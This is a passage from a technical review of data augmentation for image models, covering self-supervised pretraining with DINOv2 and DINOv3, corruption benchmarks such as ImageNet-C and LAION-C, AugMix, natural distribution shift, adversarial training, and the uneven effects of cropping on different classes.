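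On ImageNet-1k, Shared was 1.3 points behind Original but still scored well above 80%. Crop + Resize reached 78.7%. The gap between Shared and Original narrowed to 1.0 point with pretraining on the larger ImageNet-22k and to 0.4 points with 142 million images. Moutakanni and colleagues conclude that augmentation in self-supervised learning works mainly by artificially enlarging the dataset, and that invariance is useful but secondary.

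The evidence for this is strongest on the small dataset. With 142 million images, removing the pressure towards invariance lowered the score by 0.4 points, and removing the variety as well lowered it by another 0.5, so neither clearly matters more. The experiments also don't fully separate the two effects. The Shared network was less invariant than the Original one but more invariant than the networks trained without colour changes, so part of its benefit could still come from invariance.

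The result also doesn't separate the effect of extra data from that of regularisation, because showing a network each image in many colours also makes the images harder to memorise. The effect of training time suggests that augmentation helps by limiting memorisation. On ImageNet-1k, training for longer without the colour changes, blur and flips lowered accuracy, which Moutakanni and colleagues attribute to overfitting. On the two larger datasets, longer training raised accuracy and narrowed the accuracy gaps between the four settings.

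Augmentation also helped more in short training runs, even on large datasets, which none of the three explanations clearly predicts. Moutakanni and colleagues think augmentation makes optimisation easier, but they do not know how. In Chou's supervised experiments, by contrast, stronger crops helped only in long runs.

### Tuning and model size

The conclusion about small datasets depends heavily on the training settings. DINOv2 has one set of hyperparameters, such as the learning rate and weight decay, for short runs on ImageNet-1k and another for long runs on larger datasets. Crop + Resize reached 78.7% on ImageNet-1k with the first set but 49.6% with the second, about 29 points below Original.

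That loss is close to the 27.6 points reported for SimCLR. Anyone who tested only the second set would have concluded that self-supervised learning on ImageNet-1k needs all the transforms. Changing the learning rate alone raised accuracy from 49.6% to 74.2%, so it accounts for much of the difference. The earlier losses may therefore partly reflect settings that researchers had tuned for augmented training, though SimCLR and BYOL also differ from DINOv2 in other ways.

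The same problem affects the trend across datasets. Moutakanni and colleagues used the short-run settings on ImageNet-1k and the long-run settings on the other two datasets, so the first narrowing of the gap, from 1.3 to 1.0 points, may reflect the change in training as well as the change in data. The second narrowing, from 1.0 to 0.4, occurred between runs with the same settings, so it is better evidence that more data reduce the need for augmentation.

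Larger models had the opposite effect. The best setting without colour changes, blur or flips was 0.6 points behind Original for the two smallest vision transformers, 1.1 behind for the large one and 1.5 behind for the largest. Geiping and colleagues likewise found that TrivialAugment was worth more extra photographs as they made ResNet-18 wider. Both results fit the regularisation view, because a larger network can memorise more. They also fit the extra-data view if larger networks need more images.

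The benefit of augmentation also depends on the type of network. In the experiments of Geiping and colleagues, the Swin Transformer, which has many features designed specifically for images, gained little from augmentation compared with real data, while ConvMixer, a more general design, gained a lot. A network that starts with fewer assumptions about images apparently learns more from altered copies.

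Results also differ between tasks in ways the average ImageNet score doesn't show. After pretraining on 142 million images, Crop was still about two points behind Original at identifying species on iNaturalist and at labelling the pixels of scenes. With pretraining on ImageNet-22k, Crop scored 85.1% on German traffic signs against Original's 80.3%, but 76.9% on company logos against Original's 80.1%. Crop also did slightly better on several sets of satellite and medical images. Training a network to ignore changes in colour, blur and mirroring therefore affects what it learns, which can help or hurt depending on its later use.

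### Methods that need fewer transforms

*Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2023) introduced a different method, I-JEPA. The network receives part of an image and predicts the embeddings of several hidden blocks, given their positions. It is not trained to match differently coloured versions of the same picture, so the training task does not require invariance to colour.

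The best I-JEPA network reached 81.1% on ImageNet without colour transforms, which shows that a network can learn useful features without them, even from a dataset as small as ImageNet-1k. DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, reached 80.1% and iBOT reached 81.0%, both with colour changes and other hand-designed transforms. The I-JEPA network was larger than either of them and used higher-resolution images, so the comparison does not show that the methods are equally efficient.

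I-JEPA did better than DINO and iBOT at predicting depth in artificial scenes, a task that depends on spatial detail, scoring 72.4 against 53.4 and 62.8. It did worse than both at identifying species, with 47.6% against 55.9% and 57.3%. This pattern would make sense if matching augmented views leads a network to discard details of position that some tasks need.

Both I-JEPA and the Crop setting still use some augmentation. Moutakanni and colleagues point out that reconstruction methods such as I-JEPA resize images at random. Their Crop setting keeps different crops and hidden patches, so the network has to recognise that two parts of a photograph belong together. The experiments support the narrower claim in the paper's title, which refers to "domain-specific" augmentations.

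Cropping seems harder to replace than colour changes. In *Clustering Properties of Self-Supervised Learning*, Weng, An and colleagues (2025) trained ResNet-18 on 100 ImageNet classes with a method that uses one view of each image to find groups of similar pictures. In that view, replacing the random crop with a fixed central crop made the learned features considerably worse, whereas removing colour changes or blur improved them. The other views kept all their transforms, so the network still had to match altered images to less altered ones. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about training with no pressure towards colour invariance.

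### Recipes from 2025 and 2026

*DINOv3* (2025) describes one of the largest self-supervised vision models, Meta's successor to DINOv2. Its main network has 6.7 billion parameters, and its developers selected 1,689 million training images from a pool of about 17 billion. They kept the scheme of two large and eight small crops per image. To make the network more robust to changes in resolution and shape, they also added a form of augmentation that leaves the pixels unchanged and randomly rescales the coordinates used to represent each patch's position.

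The developers trained the network for a million steps on batches of 4,096 images, about 4.1 billion draws in total, so the average image appeared only about twice. A tenth of the batches came from ImageNet-1k alone, and each of its images appeared hundreds of times. The network had little chance to memorise the rest of the collection, so on the regularisation view, further random changes to those images should have helped little.

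DINOv3's dataset, though, is about twelve times the size of DINOv2's, and its largest network is about six times the size. In experiments by Moutakanni and colleagues, more data reduced the need for augmentation, and larger models increased it. Their largest dataset had 142 million images, so it is uncertain which effect is stronger at DINOv3's scale.

Smaller projects still use the older transforms. *How to Build Robust, Scalable Models for GSV-Based Indicators in Neighborhood Research* (2026) describes a model trained on a million street-view photographs with the same crops, flips, colour changes and blur that DINO used on ImageNet. *Self-supervised Pretraining of Cell Segmentation Models* (2026) describes a model pretrained on microscope images with a similar set. When its developers fine-tuned it to outline cells, they kept only very mild brightness changes and image inversion, because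 stronger augmentation lowered accuracy.

*Growing to See* (2026) applies the public DINOv3 recipe for large models to a small dataset, training a large vision transformer on ImageNet-1k for about 200 epochs. It omits the random rescaling of coordinates. Memorisation is a much greater concern than in the original DINOv3 run because training repeats the same images so many times. These choices are consistent with the finding that small datasets need more augmentation, but they are weak evidence for it, since developers often keep a recipe simply because it works.

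### Experiments that could settle the rest

The DINOv2 comparison tests variety without enforced invariance, but not enforced invariance without variety. A further experiment could make two versions of each image with different colours, use the same pair in every epoch, and require their embeddings to match. This would push the network to ignore colour while showing it very little variety. If it did nearly as well as Original, invariance would matter more than Moutakanni and colleagues suggest. Because the learning rate changed the earlier results so much, researchers would have to tune the settings separately for each dataset and model size.

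Ordinary supervised experiments cannot separate the effect of variety from that of pressure towards invariance, because stronger augmentation increases both. This limitation applies to *How to train your ViT?* (2022), in which Andreas Steiner and colleagues examined vision transformers at different dataset scales.

Researchers could test whether augmentation helps as regularisation or as extra data by comparing it with carefully tuned methods that don't change the images, such as penalties on large weights or randomly skipping layers. If these methods helped as much as flips and crops at every dataset size, the altered images would have no special role as data. The large difference in effect between horizontal and vertical flips suggests that these methods would not help as much.

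The remaining uncertainty is about scale. Geiping and colleagues repeated their measurements on ImageNet with ResNet-50 and found that similar curves fitted the results. But measuring what augmentation is worth on the whole of ImageNet would require a much larger labelled dataset for comparison. They suggest JFT-300M, Google's private set of about 300 million images, but judged it too expensive to run all their experiments that way.

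## Whether the robustness extends to changes not seen in training

Geiping and colleagues found that augmentation can make a model more accurate on noisy or blurred images. But a developer cannot train on every kind of damage that may occur in use, so it matters whether the robustness extends to changes that were not included in training.

Researchers disagree about whether augmentation makes a model robust to changes not seen in training. *Domain Generalization Through Data Augmentation* (2025), a survey, argues that varied augmentation gives general robustness. Transforms imitate differences that the model may meet elsewhere and disrupt features peculiar to the training images, so the model learns to rely on features that hold everywhere. Sceptics think that augmentation helps only against changes that resemble the training transforms, and early experiments supported them. Igor Vasiljevic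 and colleagues reported in 2016 that fine-tuning a network on one type of blur was not enough to make it cope with other types, and Robert Geirhos and colleagues found much the same for other distortions in 2018.

Whether robustness extends to unseen changes may also depend on the kind of change. In a synthetic corruption, a program degrades the test image, for instance by adding simulated fog. In a natural distribution shift, the test images are unmodified photographs from a different source. An adversarial perturbation is a small change designed by an attacker to make the model fail. A model can withstand one of these and still be vulnerable to the others.

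### How ImageNet-C measures corruption robustness

Most of the evidence on synthetic corruptions comes from ImageNet-C, a benchmark that Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. It applies 15 corruptions to ImageNet's validation images:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom blur
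- weather: snow, frost, fog and changes in brightness
- digital effects: changes in contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each corruption has five severities, which gives 75 versions of every image. If $E_{s,c}$ is a model's error rate on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, its corruption error is

$$\mathrm{CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^5E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^5E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}.$$

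Dividing by AlexNet's errors adjusts for some corruptions being harder than others. Suppose a model misclassifies 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 60% of images at the five severities of fog, and AlexNet misclassifies 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 100%. The sums are 200 and 400, so the model's corruption error for fog is 50%. The mean corruption error, or mCE, averages this figure over all 15 corruptions. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower is better.

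A model can have a low mean corruption error (mCE) simply because it classifies clean images more accurately. ResNet-50 had an mCE of 76.7%, but it also misclassified only 23.9% of clean images, against 43.5% for AlexNet. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also measured how much each model's error rose from clean to corrupted images. By that measure, robustness seemed to have declined slightly from AlexNet to ResNet.

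"Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations" discourages training on its 15 test corruptions, because the benchmark is meant to show how models handle corruptions they haven't seen. It allows training with other distortions and with ordinary crops and flips, so a model that follows these rules may still have trained on transforms similar to the test corruptions.

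### AugMix

Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019) designed *AugMix* to withstand corruptions that the developer has not foreseen. For each training image, it works as follows:

1. The program draws between one and three operations at random, such as a rotation and a reduction in the number of colour levels, and applies them in turn. It does this three times, always starting from the original image, which produces three differently altered copies.
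2. It draws three random weights $w_1,w_2,w_3$ that add up to 1 and uses them to average the three copies.
3. It draws another random number $m$ between 0 and 1 and blends the average with the original:

$$x_{\mathrm{augmix}}=m\,x+(1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3}w_i\,\mathrm{chain}_i(x).$$

4. It repeats the whole procedure to make a second blended image, and then compares the model's predictions for the original and the two blends.

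With $m=0.4$ and weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the original contributes 40% of the result and the altered copies contribute 30%, 18% and 12%. Applying many operations in a row gives variety but soon makes an image unrecognisable. Blending avoids this by keeping much of the original.

The comparison in the last step adds a consistency term to the loss:

$$L(p_0,y)+\lambda\,\mathrm{JS}(p_0;p_1;p_2),\qquad \mathrm{JS}=\tfrac13\sum_{j=0}^{2}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_j\,\|\,M).$$

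Here $p_0$ is the prediction for the original image, $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the predictions for the blends, and $M$ is the average of all three. JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when the predictions agree. In a two-class problem, if the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 for the original and 0.6 for both blends, the average is 0.7 and the divergence is about 0.054. The label $y$ is used only with the original image. The blends affect training only by pushing the model towards the same prediction for all three images, which teaches invariance explicitly.

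AugMix takes its operations from AutoAugment, but Hendrycks and colleagues removed contrast, colour, brightness, sharpness and Cutout, which overlap with ImageNet-C. They also used no noise or blur.

On CIFAR-10-C, which applies the same corruptions to CIFAR-10, the average error of four networks fell from 29.0% with crops and flips to 12.5% with AugMix. It was 23.5% with Mixup and 26.0% with the reduced version of AutoAugment. Cutout and CutMix improved accuracy on clean images but did slightly worse on corrupted ones than crops and flips alone, at 30.2% and 30.3%, so better generalisation to ordinary test images doesn't guarantee better robustness to corruption.

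On ImageNet-C, AugMix lowered the mCE of ResNet-50 from 80.6% to 68.4% and reduced the error on clean images from 23.9% to 22.4%. The drop in mCE is about 12 points from this baseline, but only about 8 points from the 76.7% that Hendrycks and Dietterich measured for a ResNet-50 with the same 23.9% clean error.

Hendrycks and colleagues added the parts of the method separately to one network to find out which mattered. The network's error on CIFAR-10-C was 26.9% with crops and flips and 11.2% with the full method. Random chains of operations, which add variety without blending or the consistency term, lowered the error by 9.9 points to 17.0%, which was more than half of the full method's improvement. Adding the consistency term to these chains gave 14.7%, and adding blending instead gave 13.1%.

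### Similarity between transforms and corruptions

AugMix's operations included none of the 15 corruptions, but some of the images it produced may still have looked like corrupted ones. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) investigated this in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*. They first trained CIFAR-10 networks with one type of transform each, overlaying several altered copies of each image as AugMix does, and tested them on motion blur. Colour transforms did not help, but geometric transforms helped considerably, probably because overlaid copies of a photograph, each shifted by a different amount, look much like a photograph taken with a moving camera.

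To measure such similarities, they used the last hidden layer of a network trained with only the default augmentation. Let $\hat f(x)$ be the features that this layer computes for an image. A transform $t$ then has the features

$$f(t)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\hat f(t(x))-\hat f(x)\big],$$

which is the average change it causes. Two transforms are similar if they change the features in similar ways, even if they work differently on the pixels.

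An augmentation scheme produces many different transforms, so comparing its average with a corruption can mislead. Mintun and colleagues showed this by training on mixtures of motion blur and impulse noise and testing on impulse noise. As they reduced the share of noisy training images, the scheme's average moved steadily away from the corruption, but the error stayed low until the share was almost zero. A network apparently needs only occasional examples of a corruption to handle it. They therefore measured the distance from the corruption to the closest transform in the scheme:

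$$d_{\mathrm{MSD}}(p_a,p_c)=\min_{a\in\mathbb{A}\sim p_a}\big\|f(a)-\mathbb{E}_{c\sim p_c}[f(c)]\big\|.$$

This is the minimal sample distance, where $p_a$ and $p_c$ are the distributions of the augmentation and the corruption, and $\mathbb{A}$ is a sample of transforms from the scheme, 100,000 in these experiments. Suppose a corruption's average features are (3, 0), and half of a scheme's transforms lie at (3, 1) and half at (−3, 1). The scheme's average is (0, 1), about 3.2 from the corruption's average, but the minimal sample distance is only 1.

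Mintun and colleagues combined nine basic transforms, five geometric and four affecting colour, in every possible way to make $2^9=512$ schemes. They trained a network with each scheme and tested it on CIFAR-10-C. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between a scheme's distance from the corruption and its error was above 0.6 (1 would mean identical orderings), so schemes closer to a corruption usually had lower error on it. The highest correlation was 0.90, for impulse noise. The three exceptions were brightness (0.27), JPEG compression (0.33) and pixelation (0.35).

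The correlation could also come from a benefit of variety itself, since a scheme with more basic transforms has more chances to produce a near match and so tends to come closer to every corruption. But individual transforms brought schemes closer to particular corruptions, which makes this explanation less likely. Including solarisation, which can create bright pixels much as impulse noise does, brought schemes much closer to impulse noise but hardly closer to motion blur. Including horizontal shifts brought them much closer to motion blur but hardly closer to impulse noise.

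### The benchmark of dissimilar corruptions

If similarity explains the gains, they should shrink on corruptions unlike those in ImageNet-C. To create a test set of such corruptions, called ImageNet-$\overline{\mathrm{C}}$, Mintun and colleagues built 30 new ones and kept the ten least similar to the old ones, including sparkles, checkerboard patterns and the rippling distortion of light passing through water. They set the severities so that a network trained with ordinary augmentation made about as many mistakes as on ImageNet-C, and they fixed this selection before testing any other augmentation.

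The table shows error rates for ResNet-50 and the improvement over ordinary augmentation in percentage points. Patch Gaussian adds noise to a random square of the image, ANT trains on noise that a second network learns to make difficult, and DeepAugment distorts an image's representation inside a network. Stylized-ImageNet changes the texture of the training images.

| Augmentation | Error, ImageNet-C | Error, ImageNet-$\overline{\mathrm{C}}$ | Gain, ImageNet-C | Gain, ImageNet-$\overline{\mathrm{C}}$ |
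|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 52.4% | 55.8% | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| ANT | 48.8% | 53.9% | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6% | 51.0% | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment + AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Every special augmentation did worse on the new corruptions. Patch Gaussian and AugMix had done equally well on ImageNet-C, but Patch Gaussian lost nearly all its advantage while AugMix kept more than half. On the CIFAR-10 version, AugMix's error rose from 11.1% to 16.0%, while the error with ordinary augmentation stayed at about 27%.

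Mintun and colleagues also tested five models whose robustness comes mainly from other sources, such as architecture or more training data. On the new benchmark, two did about as well as before or slightly worse, and three did better by 2 to 3 points, so the benchmark is not simply harder.

Still, some robustness carried over, as AugMix and DeepAugment beat ordinary augmentation on corruptions chosen to be unlike the old ones. Part of this may be due to similarity not captured by the measure. Much of the improvement came from one corruption, a type of noise that Mintun and colleagues consider conceptually close to impulse noise. Without that corruption and the checkerboard, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian had error rates of 57.3% and 57.2%, almost the same as ordinary augmentation's 57.4%. AugMix remained ahead at 54.3%. None of the methods helped much with the sparkles corruption.

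Broad augmentation can still be a good policy. In a further experiment, Mintun and colleagues trained networks on fixed pools of AugMix transforms and found that about 1,000 random transforms worked as well as the usual unlimited supply. Using only the transforms closest to the test corruptions improved accuracy by about 1 point, and using only the most distant ones lowered it by about 5. A developer therefore loses little accuracy by including transforms that are irrelevant to one corruption, and those transforms may help with another.

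This suggests that varied augmentation gives broad robustness by covering many kinds of change, without teaching the network a general rule for handling new ones. Similarly, Zhou and colleagues, and Perin and Deny, found that networks extended invariances, such as invariance to rotation, only slightly beyond their training examples. Mintun and colleagues compare the basic transforms to a training set and the corruptions to a test set. Because both sets are tiny, with around ten transforms and 15 corruptions, Mintun and colleagues recommend keeping a separate set of dissimilar corruptions for the final test.

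### Why noise training can make fog worse

Training against one corruption can also reduce robustness to another. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) explain this in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* by describing images as sums of wave patterns. Low frequencies represent broad areas of light and dark, and high frequencies fine detail. Photographs have most of their energy in the low frequencies, while random noise spreads evenly over all frequencies, so noise disturbs fine detail the most. Fog and contrast changes mainly alter the low frequencies.

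A network trained on noisy images should learn to ignore fine detail and rely more on broad patterns, which would make it more vulnerable to fog. Yin and colleagues' accuracy measurements on CIFAR-10-C fit this prediction. Adversarial training adds perturbations designed to cause errors. The AutoAugment policy in these tests leaves out its brightness and contrast operations.

| Training | Clean images | Shot noise | Fog | Contrast | Average over 15 corruptions |
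|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crops and flips | 96.3% | 67.7% | 90.0% | 82.3% | 77.3% |
| With Gaussian noise | 93.7% | 92.3% | 71.9% | 57.0% | 82.9% |
| Adversarial training | 87.3% | 82.8% | 72.6% | 77.0% | 81.0% |
| With AutoAugment | 96.9% | 78.3% | 94.6% | 95.3% | 86.1% |

Adding noise raised average accuracy across the corruptions by more than 5 points but lowered accuracy on contrast changes by 25 points. The average would therefore be a poor guide for someone installing a camera in a foggy place, where contrast is low. AutoAugment, which applies more varied changes, improved accuracy on all but one of the corruptions, though Yin and colleagues found that it made the network more sensitive to perturbations at some individual frequencies.

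The frequency account works less well for low frequencies. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog. Accuracy on the most severe fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%, so matching a corruption's frequencies is evidently not enough to make a transform a good substitute for it. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore fine detail but not broad patterns, because broad patterns carry so much of the information in photographs. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) likewise attributes the failure to low-frequency noise damaging an image's natural statistics.

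In another experiment by Yin and colleagues, robustness extended to unseen corruptions, but mostly to those similar to corruptions in training. They trained networks on all the available corruptions except one and tested them on the one left out. Compared with training on crops and flips, this improved accuracy on 12 of 13 corruptions. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 90.2% on impulse noise and from 72.7% to 94.5% on Gaussian blur. Both resemble corruptions that remained in the training set, such as shot noise and defocus blur. Accuracy improved by about 8 points on contrast but by only 0.6 points on fog, which had no obviously similar corruption in training, and it fell slightly on brightness.

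As a proposed remedy, *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (2022) added wave patterns to AugMix's operations to cover the frequencies directly. This greatly reduced the network's sensitivity to waves of every frequency, but the test perturbations were also wave patterns, so the result doesn't show that the robustness extends to other kinds of change.

### Texture and shape

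Robert Geirhos and colleagues proposed in 2019 that networks trained on ImageNet recognise objects largely by local texture, whereas people rely more on shape. Such a network might identify a cat by its fur. Yin and colleagues point out that weather and digital artefacts easily distort textures, which would help explain why corruptions cause so many errors.

They also showed that networks can extract a lot of information from cues that people hardly use. Networks trained and tested on ImageNet pictures filtered down to blobs of colour still classified more than 30% correctly. With pictures that kept only fine detail almost invisible to people, networks classified more than 50% correctly. These cues work well on ordinary test images, so normal training doesn't penalise a network for using them.

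Stylized-ImageNet is meant to weaken the reliance on texture. It repaints training images in the style of other pictures, which changes the texture but largely preserves the shapes. In experiments by Hendrycks and colleagues, it reduced the mCE from 80.6% to 73.3% but raised the error on clean images from 23.9% to 27.2%. Combining it with AugMix gave an mCE of 64.9%, lower than either method alone.

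On ImageNet-$\overline{\mathrm{C}}$, the method kept only about a third of its gain, although its benefit should hold up on unfamiliar corruptions if it taught networks to use shape in general. Mintun and colleagues suggest that changing textures helps mostly against high-frequency corruptions, which are less common in the new benchmark. This suggests that replacing textures helps against a narrower range of corruptions than the texture hypothesis implies, though it doesn't refute the hypothesis.

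### New corruptions for models trained on web images

ImageNet-C assumes that the model has not seen its corruptions in training. That was reasonable for models trained only on ImageNet, but newer models often learn from huge collections of web pictures. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) reports that noisy, blurred, foggy and heavily compressed pictures are easy to find in LAION-400M, one such collection. A model trained on it may do well on ImageNet-C without generalising to anything new, because it has already seen the corruptions.

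They therefore designed six distortions that are unlikely to occur on the web:

- Mosaic rebuilds the image from small pictures of similar colours.
- Glitched shifts horizontal strips and colour channels.
- Vertical Lines breaks the image into bent line segments.
- Geometric Shapes covers it with overlapping figures.
- Stickers adds patches from other images.
- Luminance Checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate squares.

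The benchmark applies each distortion at five strengths to 273 images from each of 16 broad classes, such as dogs, boats and chairs, for a total of about 131,000 test images. To check that the distortions are unfamiliar, Li and colleagues used a standard measure of the distance between collections of images, computed from a network's features. The distance from LAION was about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for LAION-C.

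One large vision transformer, pretrained on two billion web images, classified 99.8% of the undistorted images correctly. The table shows its accuracy on the distorted images before and after Li and colleagues fine-tuned the model on other images with the same distortions.

| Distortion | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Vertical Lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Glitched | 69.8% | 96.8% |
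| Luminance Checkerboard | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| Geometric Shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% |

The distorted images still contained enough information to classify most of them, so the low initial scores reflect a failure to generalise. The results also confirm that training on the exact test distortion is very effective, so good performance after such training is weak evidence of general robustness.

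However, current models can cope with some new distortions. Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models and 19 people, who saw each picture for 2.5 seconds. The best models roughly matched the best person on three of the six distortions (Mosaic, Glitched and Vertical Lines), although people did better on Vertical Lines at its strongest level. On the other three, the best models were far ahead. A few years earlier, people had easily outperformed models on distorted images. Glitched and Vertical Lines destroy most texture, so the best models apparently no longer depend on texture alone.

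It is unclear how much augmentation contributed, because the models differ in size, architecture and training data, and Li and colleagues did not vary augmentation separately. They also measured how far their distortions were from web images but not from common training transforms. The Stickers distortion, for example, resembles CutMix, which is common in current training recipes, so a model may have been trained on similar images through augmentation even if none appear on the web.

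### Natural distribution shift

Photographs from a new source may differ from the training images in composition, lighting, viewpoint and many other respects that nobody defined in advance. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) evaluated 204 ImageNet models, including 86 with a method intended to improve robustness. Its natural test sets included ImageNetV2, which re-creates the ImageNet test set with new photographs, and ObjectNet, which shows objects in varied scenes.

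More accurate models usually do better on shifted images too, so a fair test has to take ordinary accuracy into account. Taori and colleagues define effective robustness as

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)\big),$$

where $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is accuracy on the standard test set, $\mathrm{acc}_2$ is accuracy on the shifted one, and $\beta$ gives the shifted accuracy that standard models with the same $\mathrm{acc}_1$ typically reach. Suppose that standard models with 76% on the usual test get 64% on the shifted one, and those with 78% get 66%. If augmentation moves a model from the first pair of scores to the second, it makes 2 points fewer errors on the shifted images, but its effective robustness is still zero. Any other improvement in accuracy would have brought the same benefit.

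By this measure, most robustness methods gave little or no protection against natural shifts. Across the non-standard models, effective robustness to synthetic corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. For adversarial attacks, the correlation was −0.05. Robustness to some individual corruptions, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, was a better predictor, but training on those corruptions did not make models substantially more robust to new datasets.

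*Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) reports that carefully selected corruptions predict natural robustness better than existing benchmarks do. That would make synthetic tests more useful, but it doesn't show that training on those corruptions would improve natural robustness.

Larger and more varied datasets were the main exception, but they helped only a little, at best reducing the loss of accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points. One model trained on 300 million images had no positive effective robustness. Taori and colleagues found that training on larger subsets of ImageNet raised accuracy but did not change effective robustness. If augmentation mostly acts as more data from the same source, its failure on natural shifts is to be expected.

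Augmentation did help with ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes. DeepAugment combined with AugMix had an effective robustness of 11.2 points there, though some models trained on more data reached up to 29.1. Mintun and colleagues suggest that synthetic transforms help with real changes that look similar to them, which could explain why augmentation helps with some natural test sets and not others. They did not test this idea on real-world images.

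These results predate most of today's web-trained models. Natural shifts are harder to study in those models. Li and colleagues cite evidence that test sets based on artistic style overlap with LAION-400M. A web-trained model that recognises a painted dog may have learned from many painted dogs, so its success doesn't show that it can handle an unseen style.

### Adversarial perturbations

Corruption robustness is an average over typical damage, while adversarial robustness concerns the worst case. Hendrycks and Dietterich express the difference as

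$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\big[P(f(c(x))=y)\big]\qquad\text{and}\qquad\min_{\|\delta\|<b}P(f(x+\delta)=y).$$

The first expression averages accuracy over a set of corruptions $C$. The second takes the most harmful change $\delta$ within a limit $b$. A common limit for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, which lets an attacker change each colour value by up to 8 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

Adversarial training searches for harmful changes to the training images and trains the model on the changed images. It takes a lot of computation and lowers accuracy on clean images. Hendrycks and colleagues measured an average clean error on CIFAR-10 of 17.3% with adversarial training and 5.4% without it. Adversarial training is also prone to robust overfitting, in which accuracy on attacked test images falls after a certain point while accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising.

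Early attempts to preserve robust accuracy with augmentation failed, even though augmentation reduces ordinary overfitting. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) cites work in which Cutout and mixup slowed the decline in robust accuracy but did no better than stopping training when that accuracy peaked.

In *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021), Rebuffi and colleagues found that augmentation helped significantly when they combined it with weight averaging, which keeps a running average of the model's parameters during training and uses the averaged model at the end. Snapshots from a single training run had the same overall accuracy under attack but made different individual predictions, so they argue that combining the snapshots could correct some of their errors. Augmentation helps by reducing robust overfitting, which keeps the later snapshots good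 enough to be worth averaging.

The choice of augmentation also mattered. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* reports that on CIFAR-10 with the 8/255 limit, Cutout still suffered from robust overfitting but CutMix did not. With CutMix, the averaged model's robust accuracy kept rising throughout training and ended well above the best result of any other augmentation tested. Without averaging, mixup's best robust accuracy was well below that of ordinary crops, but with averaging it was higher.

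Augmentation therefore improved adversarial training only when the developer also averaged the weights and chose a transform that prevented robust overfitting. This does not show that augmentation protects a normally trained model against attack. Both papers date from 2021 and the CIFAR-10 images are small, so the results are limited evidence about the large models of 2025 and 2026.

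## Whether label-preserving transforms do harm

Most robustness and accuracy scores are averages, and an average can rise while the model gets worse at recognising some kinds of object. Transforms meant to preserve labels can cause this. Developers normally apply one setting to every class, and a crop that leaves a zebra recognisable may cut a small object out of the picture. An altered image can also keep its correct label but lose the detail that distinguishes it from a similar class. Even a perfectly labelled altered image adds some bias if the real data are only roughly symmetric under the transform.

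### Crop strength and accuracy by class

Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022), in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with random flips and crops. They varied only the minimum share of the image a crop could keep, from 100% down to the usual 8%, and averaged the results over 20 networks per setting. Stronger cropping raised average accuracy, but accuracy on "academic gown" fell steadily from 62% to 40%, and on "barn spider" it fell from 68% to 46%.

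With the 8% minimum, the networks averaged 77.14% accuracy. Using each class's accuracy at its own best setting would raise the average to 79.37%. That figure is somewhat too high, because picking the best of many results for each class favours lucky ones, but it suggests that a single setting makes accuracy much lower for some classes.

Balestriero and colleagues also tested each class statistically. At 99% confidence, cropping failed to improve accuracy on 2.6% of classes for ResNet-50, 0.7% for a small vision transformer and none for ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network. Such a test wrongly flags up to 1% of classes on average, so chance could explain the vision transformer result but not the ResNet-50 one.

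The losses can carry over to other tasks. When Balestriero and colleagues froze the trained networks and fitted a new last layer to identify species on iNaturalist, stronger cropping during the original training lowered accuracy on one class from 70% to 30%. That is one class out of 10,000, so the result doesn't show how common such losses are.

Researchers gave cropped images to six trained networks to find out when crops destroy labels. On average, accuracy held up until a crop kept less than about 30% of the picture. The networks could still recognise some classes from 8% of the picture, while accuracy on others began to fall at around 50%. Cutout and colour changes had similarly uneven effects. Augmentation can therefore give a model far more usable views of some classes than of others, even when the dataset has the same number of photographs of each.

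Weight decay, a penalty on large weights that never changes an image, also raised accuracy on some classes and lowered it on others, so destroyed labels do not fully explain why augmentation harms some classes. Any regularisation that suits most classes may be too strong for a few.

### When a crop removes the object

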